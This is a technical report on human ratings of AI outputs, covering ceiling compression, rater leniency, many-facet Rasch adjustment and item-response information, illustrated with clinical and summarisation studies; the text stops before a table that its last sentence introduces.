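# Human Ratings of AI Outputs: Ceiling Compression, Discriminating Power and Validity

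## How people rate AI outputs, and what a ceiling is

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what a system produces, such as an answer to a question or a summary of an article. They often rate a quality such as helpfulness or safety on a short scale, 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Developers and researchers treat these ratings as evidence of how good a system is. As systems improve, many ratings land at or near the top of the scale. Researchers can then ask whether the ratings pile up there, whether they still distinguish one system from another, and whether they measure what people think they measure. These are separate questions, because ratings that pile up may still distinguish two systems, and any difference between systems' ratings may reflect something other than helpfulness or safety.

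### Who grades, and what the grades are for

Crowd workers do much of the grading. Developers recruit them through marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or through annotation companies, which also hire subject-matter experts for temporary projects. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) contrasts this workforce with the people who score essays for large educational tests, many of whom do it for years after careful training. Rater pools in AI work may be smaller, less trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can shift the results.

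Experts grade outputs when a layperson could not tell a good one from a bad one. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians judged notes that an AI system called Hyperscribe had drafted from recordings of medical visits. The work took 919 hours over five months, which partly explains why experts grade a small share of what AI systems write. Academic studies often use students as raters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Users also grade outputs, typically with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Unlike a hired rater, a user asked the question to meet a need of their own.

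A hired rater usually sees the request, one or more outputs, and any material needed to check them, such as the source article or the patient's record. For helpfulness, the rater judges how well the output does what the person wanted. For safety, the rater judges whether the output contains something harmful or would help someone do harm. Some projects ask for separate ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity, and others leave the rater to combine them into one score.

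Developers use the scores to compare systems, to train them and to help decide whether a new version is fit for release. A summarisation project at OpenAI, whose data Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyse, used human judgements for both training and comparison. People first chose the better of two machine-written summaries. The developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then trained the summariser to produce text that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. To compare the resulting summarisers, the project had 15 trained raters score summaries of news articles on 7-point scales. When deciding whether to release a new version, a developer can compare its scores with those of the version already in use. Shah and colleagues designed their method to allow this comparison at every revision without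 a new round of expert review.

### Two formats and a rubric

The OpenAI project used both of the main rating formats. An **absolute rating** is a score given to one output on a fixed scale. A **pairwise comparison** is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. Absolute ratings are easy to average and to read, since a 6 out of 7 has some meaning by itself, but the scale has a maximum. Comparisons have no such limit, because one of two excellent outputs can still be better, but they don't show whether either output is any good. Clinicians in the Hyperscribe study used one of the formats in between, picking the single best and the single worst of three to five notes for the same visit.

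Absolute ratings normally come with a rubric, a set of instructions that ties points on the scale to descriptions, or anchors. The rubric from the OpenAI project, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reprint, covers four qualities. In shortened form it runs:

| Quality | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
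| Accuracy | Completely wrong or made up | At least one substantial claim is absent from the source or contradicts it | No incorrect statements or misleading implications |
| Coverage | Nothing relevant to the source | At least one important piece of information is missing | All the important information is there |
| Overall quality | Terrible | Okay, but with significant room for improvement | Excellent |

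The accuracy scale also has an anchor at 5, which is the highest score a summary can get if it contains any unsupported statement, however small. The scores of 2, 3 and 6 have no description, so raters must interpolate. The top anchors for coherence, accuracy and coverage all describe the absence of a fault. Two summaries without an error therefore both earn a 7 for accuracy, even if one handles a difficult passage with more care, and raters have no reason under the rubric to use the 6. Consistent with this, most of the 15 raters used the lower end of the scale sparingly and gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence.

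### Ceiling compression

**Latent quality** is the underlying quality that a rating is meant to reflect, which nobody observes directly. If we picture it as an endless line, the rating scale is a series of cut points along that line. Every output beyond the last cut point gets the top score, however far beyond it lies. **Ceiling compression** is the clustering of ratings at or near the highest score, so that outputs of different quality get the same or nearly the same score.

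"Ceiling compression" is a new term, and its use varies. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models rate their own work on scales of 1 to 10. They used the term for the percentage of scores at the maximum, which was 37.3% for the models' confidence in their answers. Shah and colleagues use it more loosely, for scores that cluster near the maximum as the AI system improves. Their scores came from rubrics that a language model applied to notes. In this report, the term applies to ratings by people, and a separate term, **ceiling rate**, refers to the share of ratings at the highest possible score.

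Compression is also distinct from **discriminating power**, which is how well a set of ratings separates outputs or systems that differ in latent quality. Compressed ratings often have low discriminating power. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected models' ratings of their own confidence and effort, and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where the scores were more spread out (a rank correlation of 0.32). The effort ratings showed no such link (0.04), so a narrow spread does not by itself make scores uninformative.

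### Measuring the pile-up

Four figures describe how heavily ratings cluster at the top of the scale: the ceiling rate, the distance of the mean from the maximum, the spread, and the skew. Suppose two systems, A and B, each receive 50 ratings for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. System A gets 42 fives, 6 fours and 2 threes, and System B gets 45 fives, 4 fours and 1 three.

For A the mean is (42 × 5 + 6 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 50 = 240 / 50 = 4.80. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which for A is √(12 / 50) = 0.49. Skew measures how lopsided the ratings are. It is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is negative when the ratings have a long tail towards the low scores. For A it is −0.288 / 0.118, or about −2.4. The same steps give the values for B in the table.

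| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling rate | 84% | 90% |
| Mean | 4.80 | 4.88 |
| Distance of the mean from the maximum | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Skew | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |

The distance from the maximum is the most informative line for anyone who plans to build a better system. A third system could score at most 0.12 points higher than B, however much better it was. The median doesn't distinguish the two systems, since it is 5 for both and would stay at 5 with far fewer ratings of 5.

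No single figure is enough, and the standard deviation in particular can mislead. In the first version of Hyperscribe that Shah and colleagues tested, the median rubric score was 84.0% and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores, ran from 54.2% to 90.0%. In the fifth version the median was 94.7% and the range ran from 81.0% to 100%, so at least a quarter of the scores had hit the maximum. The interquartile range shrank by almost half, but the standard deviation fell by only about a sixth, from 33.1 to 27.9, because some notes still scored very low. Shah and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report the variance, the interquartile range and the margins between outputs alongside any measure of agreement between raters. Several of them work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and paid for the clinicians' work, so the rise in quality needs independent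 confirmation, though the reporting advice does not depend on it.

### The 15% convention

Researchers who build health questionnaires have long had a rule of thumb for when a ceiling rate is too high. *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice* (McHorney and Tarlov, 1995) reviewed five surveys of patients' health and failed any scale on which more than 15% of respondents had the best or the worst possible score. *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (Terwee et al., 2007) gave criteria for ceilings and many other properties, and later reviews such as *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery* cite it for the same 15% limit.

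The 15% limit is a convention. McHorney and Tarlov set it by definition, and Terwee and colleagues drew their criteria from existing guidelines and consensus within their own group. Other studies use different limits. *Assessment of the Psychometric Properties of the Tampa Scale of Kinesiophobia (TSK)*, a study of a questionnaire on fear of movement, uses 20%, and for the total score it also counts people a few points short of the maximum. *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis 24 Items Questionnaire* uses 30%, so a question about pain passed even though 24.1% of patients had the top score. It would have failed at either 20% or 15%. *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Young Disability Questionnaire-Spine into Turkish* uses 15%, and a question about sleep narrowly passed at 14.6%.

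The convention also fits AI ratings poorly, because it suits questionnaires that add many answers into one long scale. If raters spread their scores evenly over a single five-point scale, 20% would be fives and the rule would already flag a ceiling. On a seven-point scale, an even spread puts 14.3% at the top, just under the limit. The surveys that McHorney and Tarlov reviewed provide some evidence of the same problem. In a study of chronically ill patients, charts with one question and five levels had an average ceiling rate of 37%, compared with 23% for a longer survey, although the two did not measure exactly the same things. The choice of cut-off makes no difference for systems A and B, since 84% and 90% exceed all of the cut-offs.

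### Three readings of the same scores

The diagnostics show that the ratings of A and B have piled up, but they don't show why. At least three explanations fit the same 100 numbers.

Both systems may be excellent, in which case the fives are correct and the 8 outputs from A and 5 from B that scored lower are occasional slips. Any differences among the fives may be too small to matter. One clinician in the Hyperscribe study described trying to separate the best note from the worst as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference."

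The test may have been easy. Suppose any competent system would earn a five on 40 of the 50 requests, and on the other ten A earned 2 fives and B earned 5. The totals are still 42 and 45, but on the ten harder requests A's ceiling rate was 20% and B's was 50%. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes the same problem in a study where 508 of 569 mock jurors put a firearms examiner's comparison in the top two categories of reliability. Its explanation is that the scenario could not detect changes in the jurors' views, much as an exam with a class average of 95 cannot separate students who understand the material extremely well from those who have only partly mastered it.

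The raters may instead have been lenient. **Leniency** is a rater's tendency to score the same output higher than other raters do, and **severity** is the tendency to score it lower. Suppose this panel gave a five to any output without a visible mistake. A more severe panel might lower 17 of A's 42 fives and 30 of B's 45 to fours and leave the other scores unchanged. The means would then be 4.46 for A and 4.28 for B, reversing the order of the two systems.

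Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that the many 7s in the OpenAI ratings might reflect either the true quality of the summaries or the raters' inability to tell the score levels apart. Three of the 15 raters did not show the same pile-up of 7s, and the statistical analysis found the same three to be relatively severe. This suggests that the pile-up is partly due to the raters, though many summaries had only one rater, so the comparison is indirect. In the model used for that analysis, the chance of a higher score depends on the quality of the output, minus the difficulty of the criterion, minus the severity of the rater. A high score can therefore come from a good output, an easy criterion or a lenient rater, and the score alone cannot show which.

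### Reliability and validity

**Reliability** is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from error. It depends on how many people rate each output, so Li and colleagues report one figure for a single rater and another for the average of their twelve students.

**Validity** is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a rating. If raters all mistook length for helpfulness, their scores would be highly reliable but poor evidence that the longer answers helped anyone.

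## Where ratings pile up at the top, and why

Ratings of AI outputs pile up at the top in some studies and spread out in others. The pile-up has at least five possible causes: good outputs, easy prompts, top scale points that each cover a wide range of quality, lenient raters, and flaws that raters don't notice. Several causes usually act together, so most of the evidence for any one of them is indirect.

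### Two panels that gave high scores

In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026), three psychologists who specialise in the disorder scored 90 treatment plans on five-point scales. On every quality they rated, more than 95% of their scores were fours or fives. People with this disorder are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others find slight or cannot see. Each plan was an exposure hierarchy, a list of exercises ordered from easy to hard, in which the patient faces a feared situation without, for example, checking a mirror. GPT-5 wrote 72 of the plans for invented patients, and specialist clinicians wrote the other 18 for some of the same patients. The raters did not know the source of any plan, and the researchers had told them that they were reviewing trainees' work.

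The AI-written lists averaged 4.90 out of 5 for safety and the expert-written lists 4.89, with a ceiling rate of 90.0% across both. The ceiling rate was only 46.7% for variability, or how well the exercises cover the expected range of difficulty. Variability was also the only quality on which the two sources differed significantly; the experts averaged 4.54 and GPT-5 4.39. A ceiling may have hidden a similar gap in safety, or the two sets of lists may have been equally safe.

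Physicians who reviewed a diagnostic chatbot were nearly as positive, but their scores clustered one point lower. In *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, Tabassum and Kaiser (2025) asked 17 physicians in Dhaka to judge a system that questions users about their symptoms and ranks conditions that might explain them. Average scores on the 18 survey items ranged from 4.06 to 4.41 out of 5, and none of the 306 ratings fell below 3. The median for every item was 4, and the averages imply that only about 69 ratings (23%) were fives, so a better chatbot could still have scored noticeably higher.

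These physicians gave the chatbot one overall score per item instead of scoring each answer, which can hide uneven performance. In the researchers' tests with invented patients, the chatbot always ranked the right condition first for 11 of its 14 conditions. It did so only half the time for hepatitis B and a third of the time for viral fever, although the right condition was always among its top three. Even so, 16 of the 17 physicians rated the plausibility of its top predictions 4 or 5.

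### Three studies with more low scores

Physicians who tested AI-drafted summaries at an eye clinic in Freiburg were much more critical. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained an older OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family to write the closing summary of a medical letter. Over about six months in 2023, physicians used a purpose-built tool to test 769 drafts based on real patients' anonymised records. They rated 25.2% of the drafts "disturbing", 20.9% neutral, 37.7% "helpful" and only 12.2% "excellent". The other 3.9% had no rating.

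Swedish clinicians also used more of the scale when they judged written psychological advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 licensed clinicians score answers to readers' questions from a newspaper advice column. Some were the experts' published answers, and the others came from a chatbot based on GPT-4. On scales from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very high), the AI answers averaged 3.45 to 3.67 for scientific quality and three kinds of empathy, with standard deviations of about one point. The experts' answers averaged 3.05 to 3.39.

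The harshest ratings came from a *BMJ Open* audit of health advice from chatbots. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five popular chatbots, and two experts rated the answers. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The other 50.4% of answers were in the best of the three categories, which is a severe ceiling by the 15% convention, even though the experts rated nearly half the answers problematic.

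### What differs between the studies

| Material | Prompts | Highest score | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy exercises (GPT-5) | Invented patients | "Strongly agree" that the list is safe | 3 specialists, who believed that trainees had written the lists | 90.0% fives for safety |
| Diagnostic chatbot (GPT-4o) | 14 common conditions | 5 out of 5 | 17 physicians, who knew that the research team had built the system | About 23% fives and 74% fours |
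| Eye-clinic summaries (GPT-3 family) | Records of real patients | "Excellent" | Physicians | 12.2% excellent |
| Psychological advice (GPT-4) | Questions from newspaper readers | "Very high" | 43 clinicians, who also guessed which answers were AI-written | Averages of 3.45 to 3.67 |
| Health questions (five chatbots) | Questions written to provoke misinformation | "Non-problematic" | 2 experts per subject | 50.4% non-problematic |

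The rows differ in too many ways for any single difference to explain the results. The eye-clinic drafts came from a much weaker model than the therapy exercises did. The scales are also worded differently, and calling something "excellent" is a stronger claim than strongly agreeing that a plan meets safety standards.

None of the ratings in the five studies were used to decide how to treat a patient, so raters faced no consequences for being too generous. The eye-clinic physicians may have come closest to facing any, because they were judging a kind of text that physicians otherwise write themselves and would have to correct.

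These five studies show that a ceiling is not inevitable, even when experts rate a capable system on a short scale. They cannot show how common ceilings are, because they are not a representative sample of AI evaluations. Measuring that would take a survey of ceiling rates across many systems, tasks and rater pools.

### Good outputs

Some ratings are high because the outputs are good. The best evidence comes from studies in which raters judged several systems on the same questions. In *Evaluating large language models in patient education* (2026), raters scored answers to ten questions that patients might ask about a hip operation. ChatGPT's answers got a 4 or 5 for accuracy in 86.7% of the ratings, compared with 30% for Gemini's. Easy questions or generous raters alone would have produced high scores for Gemini too.

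ChatGPT's answers were also often more than four times as long as Gemini's. Its answer on the risks of the surgery was 918 words long, while Gemini's was 195. Raters may have mistaken detail for accuracy, so the gap in scores may be larger than the gap in quality.

Chatbots also did better than human experts in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026), which covers questions about weight-loss surgery. Raters could give a 0 to answers that were inaccurate or lacked key information, and a −1 to answers that were completely wrong, misleading or potentially harmful. They gave one of these two scores to 17.34% of the experts' answers and 5.36% of the chatbots'. Since the raters were willing to give low scores, general leniency is a poor explanation for the chatbots' results.

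In a predecessor to the therapy study, Bernstein, Jaroszewski and Jacoby (2025) had GPT-4 write exposure hierarchies for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and blinded clinicians compared them with experts' lists. Jonathan and colleagues report that ratings of the two sources differed by more than one standard deviation on four of the five qualities. In the therapy study, which used GPT-5 and body dysmorphic disorder, that gap almost vanished on four of five. The better model is one likely reason, but the disorder, the fictional patients and the raters changed too. Exercises for body dysmorphic disorder draw on a narrower range of situations, which may make them easier for a model to write.

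### Easy prompts

Easy questions can also produce high scores. In 2023, *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* took 13 questions from a US National Cancer Institute web page that corrects common myths. Reviewers who did not know the source of each answer judged 96.9% of ChatGPT's answers accurate, compared with 100% of the institute's own. These are among the best-known misconceptions in medicine, and the institute's answers may have been in ChatGPT's training data. The result does not show how well ChatGPT would answer questions about a rare cancer or an unusual combination of drugs.

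Tiller and colleagues, by contrast, wrote prompts designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are in ordinary use. The share of answers with the top rating therefore depends partly on which prompts the researchers choose, and neither 96.9% nor 50.4% measures a chatbot's general accuracy.

Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, because the systems and the rating criteria stay the same. In the *BMJ Open* audit, some prompts were closed questions, often with one correct answer, and others were open requests that typically called for a list. There were 49 highly problematic answers, and BMJ Group reports that 40 of them came from open prompts. A list gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake than a single answer does, which may explain some of the difference.

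The therapy study also had easier and harder cases, because Jonathan and colleagues varied the patients' insight, meaning how far they recognise that their beliefs about their appearance are inaccurate. A patient without insight may see no point in the exercises and find them more distressing. The average safety score was lower for patients with no insight than for patients with good insight, by 0.25 for GPT-5's lists and by 0.22 for the experts' lists. For patients with limited insight, all three raters gave all six of the experts' lists a five for safety, so if the test had included only these patients, every safety score for the experts' lists would have been the maximum.

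About a third of real patients with the disorder hold their beliefs with delusional conviction, and so did a third of the invented patients. Leaving those invented patients out would have made the safety scores even higher without any change in the model.

### Coarse top anchors

A top score may require very little, as it does for accuracy in the OpenAI rubric. If such low requirements contribute to ceilings, ratings of the same outputs should pile up at the top on undemanding criteria and spread out on demanding ones.

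Arens and colleagues found this pattern in a second part of their study, in which four physicians scored AI-drafted summaries on a four-point scale. The physicians gave the top score in 118 of 186 ratings (63%) for formal correctness, but in only 43 of 186 (23%) for medical correctness. The raters and the scale were the same for both, so they can't explain the difference, which arises because a well-formed summary is easier to produce than a medically correct one.

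An undemanding criterion can hide differences between chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026), four chatbots each answered 11 questions about a wrist injury. None of the 44 answers met the criterion for potentially harmful advice, so all four chatbots had a perfect record. On the stricter criterion of whether an answer contained any inaccurate or misleading statement, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each failed on 4 of 11 answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity failed on none.

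*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) likewise found no detectable difference between five chatbots on a yes-or-no judgement of safety. All five gave some unsafe or potentially unsafe advice on diabetic nerve pain. They did differ in accuracy, in how easily a patient could act on the advice, and most of all in how well it matched clinical guidelines.

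These comparisons change the whole criterion, so they don't isolate the effect of how the top score is described. A direct test would reword only that description and use the same outputs and raters. Jonathan and colleagues recommend scales with more points, such as ten, and descriptions of what each score looks like in practice, but have not tested whether either change would have lowered their 90.0% ceiling rate.

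### Lenient raters

Raters may give high scores out of habit. The three specialists in the therapy study received written instructions and a rubric but had no practice round, no example lists with agreed scores, and no discussion of how to score. Jonathan and colleagues warn that the specialists' close agreement may partly reflect shared rating habits. If all three tend to give a five unless something is wrong, they will agree almost perfectly, and readers can learn little about the lists from their agreement.

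Raters may also be lenient on purpose. In a workplace appraisal, for example, a manager who gives an employee a low score has to work with that employee afterwards and may have to defend the score. A crowd worker who scores an anonymous summary has no such relationship to protect. The physicians in Dhaka were between these two cases, because they answered anonymously but knew that the people running the survey had built the chatbot. Tabassum and Kaiser list a wish to please as a possible source of bias.

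Some of the physicians may have been polite in their ratings. Every physician gave the system a 4 or 5 overall, but only 6 of the 17 answered "Yes" when asked whether it had a future in healthcare. The other 11 chose "Possibly". This is weak evidence of leniency, because physicians could reasonably admire a prototype and still doubt that it was ready for patients. But it shows that the high scores were not an endorsement for clinical use.

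Raters' beliefs about who wrote a text may also affect their scores. The Swedish clinicians could not reliably tell AI advice from expert advice, but they gave much higher scores to answers they thought an expert had written. For emotional empathy, those answers averaged 4.12, compared with 2.42 for answers they attributed to AI. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts. Clinicians may also have concluded that a person wrote an answer because they found it warm and sensible.

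### Separating severity from quality

Researchers can correct for some differences between raters after the ratings are in. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this for the OpenAI summary ratings with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. The facets are the things that influence a score, in this case the output, the criterion and the rater. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 6 and 7, the model describes how likely the higher one is relative to the lower one:

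log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

On the left, Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that output *n* gets score *k* on criterion *i* from rater *j*, and Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the probability that it gets the next score down. The logarithm of their ratio is 0 when the two scores are equally likely and positive when the higher score is more likely. The terms on the right are:

- **θₙ**, the latent quality of the output. Better outputs have higher values.
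- **δᵢ**, the difficulty of the criterion. A criterion that almost any output satisfies has a low value.
- **ρⱼ**, the severity of the rater. Severe raters have positive values and lenient raters have negative ones.
- **τⱼₖ**, the threshold between scores *k* − 1 and *k* for that rater. A high threshold means that the rater is reluctant to take that particular step up the scale.

Suppose that a lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a severe rater has a severity of 1, that the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and that the threshold between 6 and 7 is 0.5 for both raters. For an output of quality 2, the lenient rater's log-odds are 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2, which makes a 7 about 7.4 times as likely as a 6. The severe rater's log-odds are 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0, so a 6 and a 7 are equally likely. For a worse output, of quality 1, the lenient rater's log-odds are 1, which makes a 7 about 2.7 times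 as likely as a 6. If the severe rater scored the better output and the lenient rater scored the worse one, the difference in severity would tend to make raw scores favour the worse output.

The model can estimate raters' severity only if their ratings overlap. When two raters score the same summary on the same criterion, the summary's quality and the criterion's difficulty are the same for both, so a consistent gap between their scores must come from the raters. Overlap can be indirect. If raters A and B share some summaries, and B and C share others, the model can compare A with C through B.

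Without such links, the calculation can't distinguish a severe rater with good summaries from an average rater with average ones. If nobody else scored a rater's summaries, we could add 1 to that rater's severity and 1 to the quality of each summary, and the equation would predict the same scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore advise evaluators to get several ratings per output, for example three to five, and to mix the raters across outputs.

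The thresholds instead capture how much of the scale a rater uses. When a rater's thresholds are far apart, only a very good or very bad summary gets an extreme score, and most scores fall in the middle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the reverse relationship at one point, but they interpret their results this way. Rater 10, one of the 15 raters, stood out both for severity and for keeping to the middle of the scale.

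### How the adjustment changed the ranking

Most of the 19 sources of summaries in the OpenAI data are versions of language models. The others include people and a baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article. The model with the highest average raw score was T5, which was trained on example summaries. A model trained on summaries from the same news collection came second, and one trained with human feedback came third.

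Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, and the human-feedback model moved up to second place. When they added the rater terms, two human-feedback models took the top two places, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. They attribute the change to the severe raters, including Rater 10, who had scored the leading human-feedback model. A developer relying on the raw averages might have picked a different system.

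The evidence is too limited to treat the new ranking as the correct one. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept and want to see them repeated with more ratings and more criteria. They did not compare either ranking with an independent measure of summary quality. Only 371 summaries were rated by two or more people, and agreement between those raters was modest.

Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater who does this lowers every system's average by a similar amount, so severity alone should not change the order much. The reordering must come partly from raters skipping some systems, from differences in how raters used the scale, or from chance.

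Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the model separately for each system, because they could not estimate one model for all the systems at once. A rater can therefore appear severe towards one system and lenient towards another, and some of that apparent severity may be a difference in the quality of the systems. Comparing the adjusted averages also assumes that zero means the same thing in all 19 fits, which separate fitting does not guarantee.

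Even with ideal data, the model could not detect leniency that all the raters share. If we add 1 to every rater's severity and 1 to every output's quality, all the predicted scores stay the same. The model therefore measures a rater's severity only relative to the rest of the panel. For the same reason, if every rater overlooks a false statement in a summary, the resulting high scores raise the model's estimate of the summary's quality.

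### Flaws that raters do not notice

Crowd workers overlook false statements, especially in confident writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) showed this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using models now several generations old, such as Llama 2 and Falcon. They told the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, without showing the crowd workers these instructions. The workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, among other faults. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

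The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. Compared with answers written without any instruction about tone, the crowd workers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors, while the researchers found that they contained fewer. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. They acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, though the checks are probably closer to the truth than the crowd workers' quick judgements.

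Raters can miss errors, and they may also give little weight to the ones they notice. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers to mark specific errors and another group to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Factual errors take more effort to detect than refusals, which are obvious at a glance. The workers who marked errors also agreed with one another least about factual errors.

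More assertive answers also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The confident tone may have misled raters, but better answers may also be more assertive. If tone does raise scores, training a model on such ratings could make it more confident without making it more accurate.

The chatbots in the later *BMJ Open* audit wrote in the style that had misled the crowd workers. BMJ Group notes that their answers were consistently confident, with few caveats and only two refusals in 250. Experts still found problems in about half of the answers. Their subject knowledge and fixed criteria probably helped, but the prompts also made errors more likely. Tiller and colleagues did not ask crowd workers to rate the same answers, so it is unclear how many of the problems an ordinary rater would have missed.

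Experts can also notice a flaw that their scores do not reflect. The raters in the therapy study could add written comments, and 30 of the 43 they wrote were about exercises being too hard or too easy for the patient. One list, for a 15-year-old with no insight, included spending at least an hour at a large, brightly lit social event without makeup. The rating form had an item for whether a list covered a range of difficulty, but none for whether that difficulty suited the patient.

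GPT-5's lists averaged 4.66 out of 5 for overall quality, but at least one specialist commented on a difficulty problem in about a third of them. These comments are better evidence of a gap in the rating form than of a difference between GPT-5 and the experts. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that the experts matched the difficulty to the patient better, since 26 of the 30 comments were about GPT-5's lists. However, GPT-5 wrote 80% of the lists, so about 24 of the comments would be expected to be about its lists if the two sources were equally good. Raters made such a comment about 34.7% of GPT-5's lists and 22.2% of the experts' lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

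## What compressed ratings can still tell apart

Ratings that pile up at the top of the scale can still have discriminating power, but how much depends on whether we are comparing outputs or systems. Discriminating power is how reliably the better of two outputs gets the higher score, or the better of two systems gets the higher average. Compression can make two outputs almost impossible to tell apart, but with enough ratings we may still be able to tell apart the systems that produced them.

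### Single outputs and whole systems

The invented systems A and B each got 50 ratings on a five-point scale, with 84% fives for A and 90% for B. If we draw one rated output from each system at random, the scores tie just over three-quarters of the time, nearly always because both are fives. B's output scores higher about 15% of the time, and A's about 9%. A single pair of ratings is therefore very weak evidence of which output is better.

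The averages of 4.80 and 4.88 are more useful, because errors in individual ratings partly cancel out. The standard error of the difference between two averages is how far that difference typically strays from its true value by chance. For *n* ratings per system, it is

√((s_A² + s_B²) / n)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the ratings, here 0.49 and 0.38. With 50 ratings per system the standard error is 0.088, which is larger than the gap of 0.08, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 ratings per system and the same mix of scores, the standard error would be 0.020 and the gap would be four times as large. Random pairs of outputs would still tie just as often.

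Averaging removes errors that vary from one rating to the next, but not a bias that all raters share. It also can't distinguish two systems that both get only fives.

### The threshold model

A threshold model explains why some differences survive compression and others do not. The rater forms an impression of the output, which equals its latent quality plus some error, and gives the top score if the impression exceeds a cut-off:

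P(top score) = P(θ + ε > τ) = Φ((θ − τ) / σ)

Here θ is the latent quality of the output, ε is the rater's error, τ is the top cut-off and σ is the standard deviation of ε. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability.

An output exactly at the cut-off gets the top score half the time. The chance rises to 84% at one standard deviation above the cut-off, 97.7% at two, 99.87% at three and 99.997% at four. The last step is as large in latent quality as the others but adds only about a tenth of a percentage point.

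The chance of each of the other scores is likewise the area under the normal curve within that score's part of the latent line, as *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) explains.

We can also apply the model to all of a system's outputs together. The impressions then vary with both output quality and rater error, and we set the standard deviation of this combined variation to 1. With a ceiling rate of 84%, A's mean is 0.99 standard deviations above the top cut-off. With a rate of 90%, B's mean is 1.28 above it. The cut-off is the same for both, so B's mean is 0.29 higher. Using the share of ratings that are at least a four, 96% for A and 98% for B, gives almost the same difference, 0.30. A gap of only 0.08 points between the averages therefore corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations on the latent scale, although 50 ratings per system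 are too few to estimate it well.

### Why information runs out above the top cut-off

Psychometricians call the precision that a score provides its information. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, set out the graded response model for test answers that earn one of several ordered scores instead of a simple right or wrong. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to scores that language models give to texts and images, but the mathematics is the same for human raters. The chance that an output gets a score of at least *k* is

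P(Y ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − τₖ)))

The curve rises from 0 to 1 as quality passes the cut-off τₖ. It closely resembles the normal version but has slightly thicker tails. The discrimination *a* determines how steep the curve is. A rater who makes large errors has a low *a*, because their chance of giving the score rises only gradually with quality.

If we record only whether an output got the top score, with probability P, then the information in one rating is

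I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

The textbook chapter *Item Response Theory* gives this formula and the standard error of the quality estimate, 1/√I. Information peaks at the cut-off, where P is 0.5, because small differences in quality affect the rating most there. It shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1. The information from independent ratings adds up, so we can calculate how many ratings one output needs for a given precision. The table gives these numbers for *a* = 1 and a standard error of 0.5.

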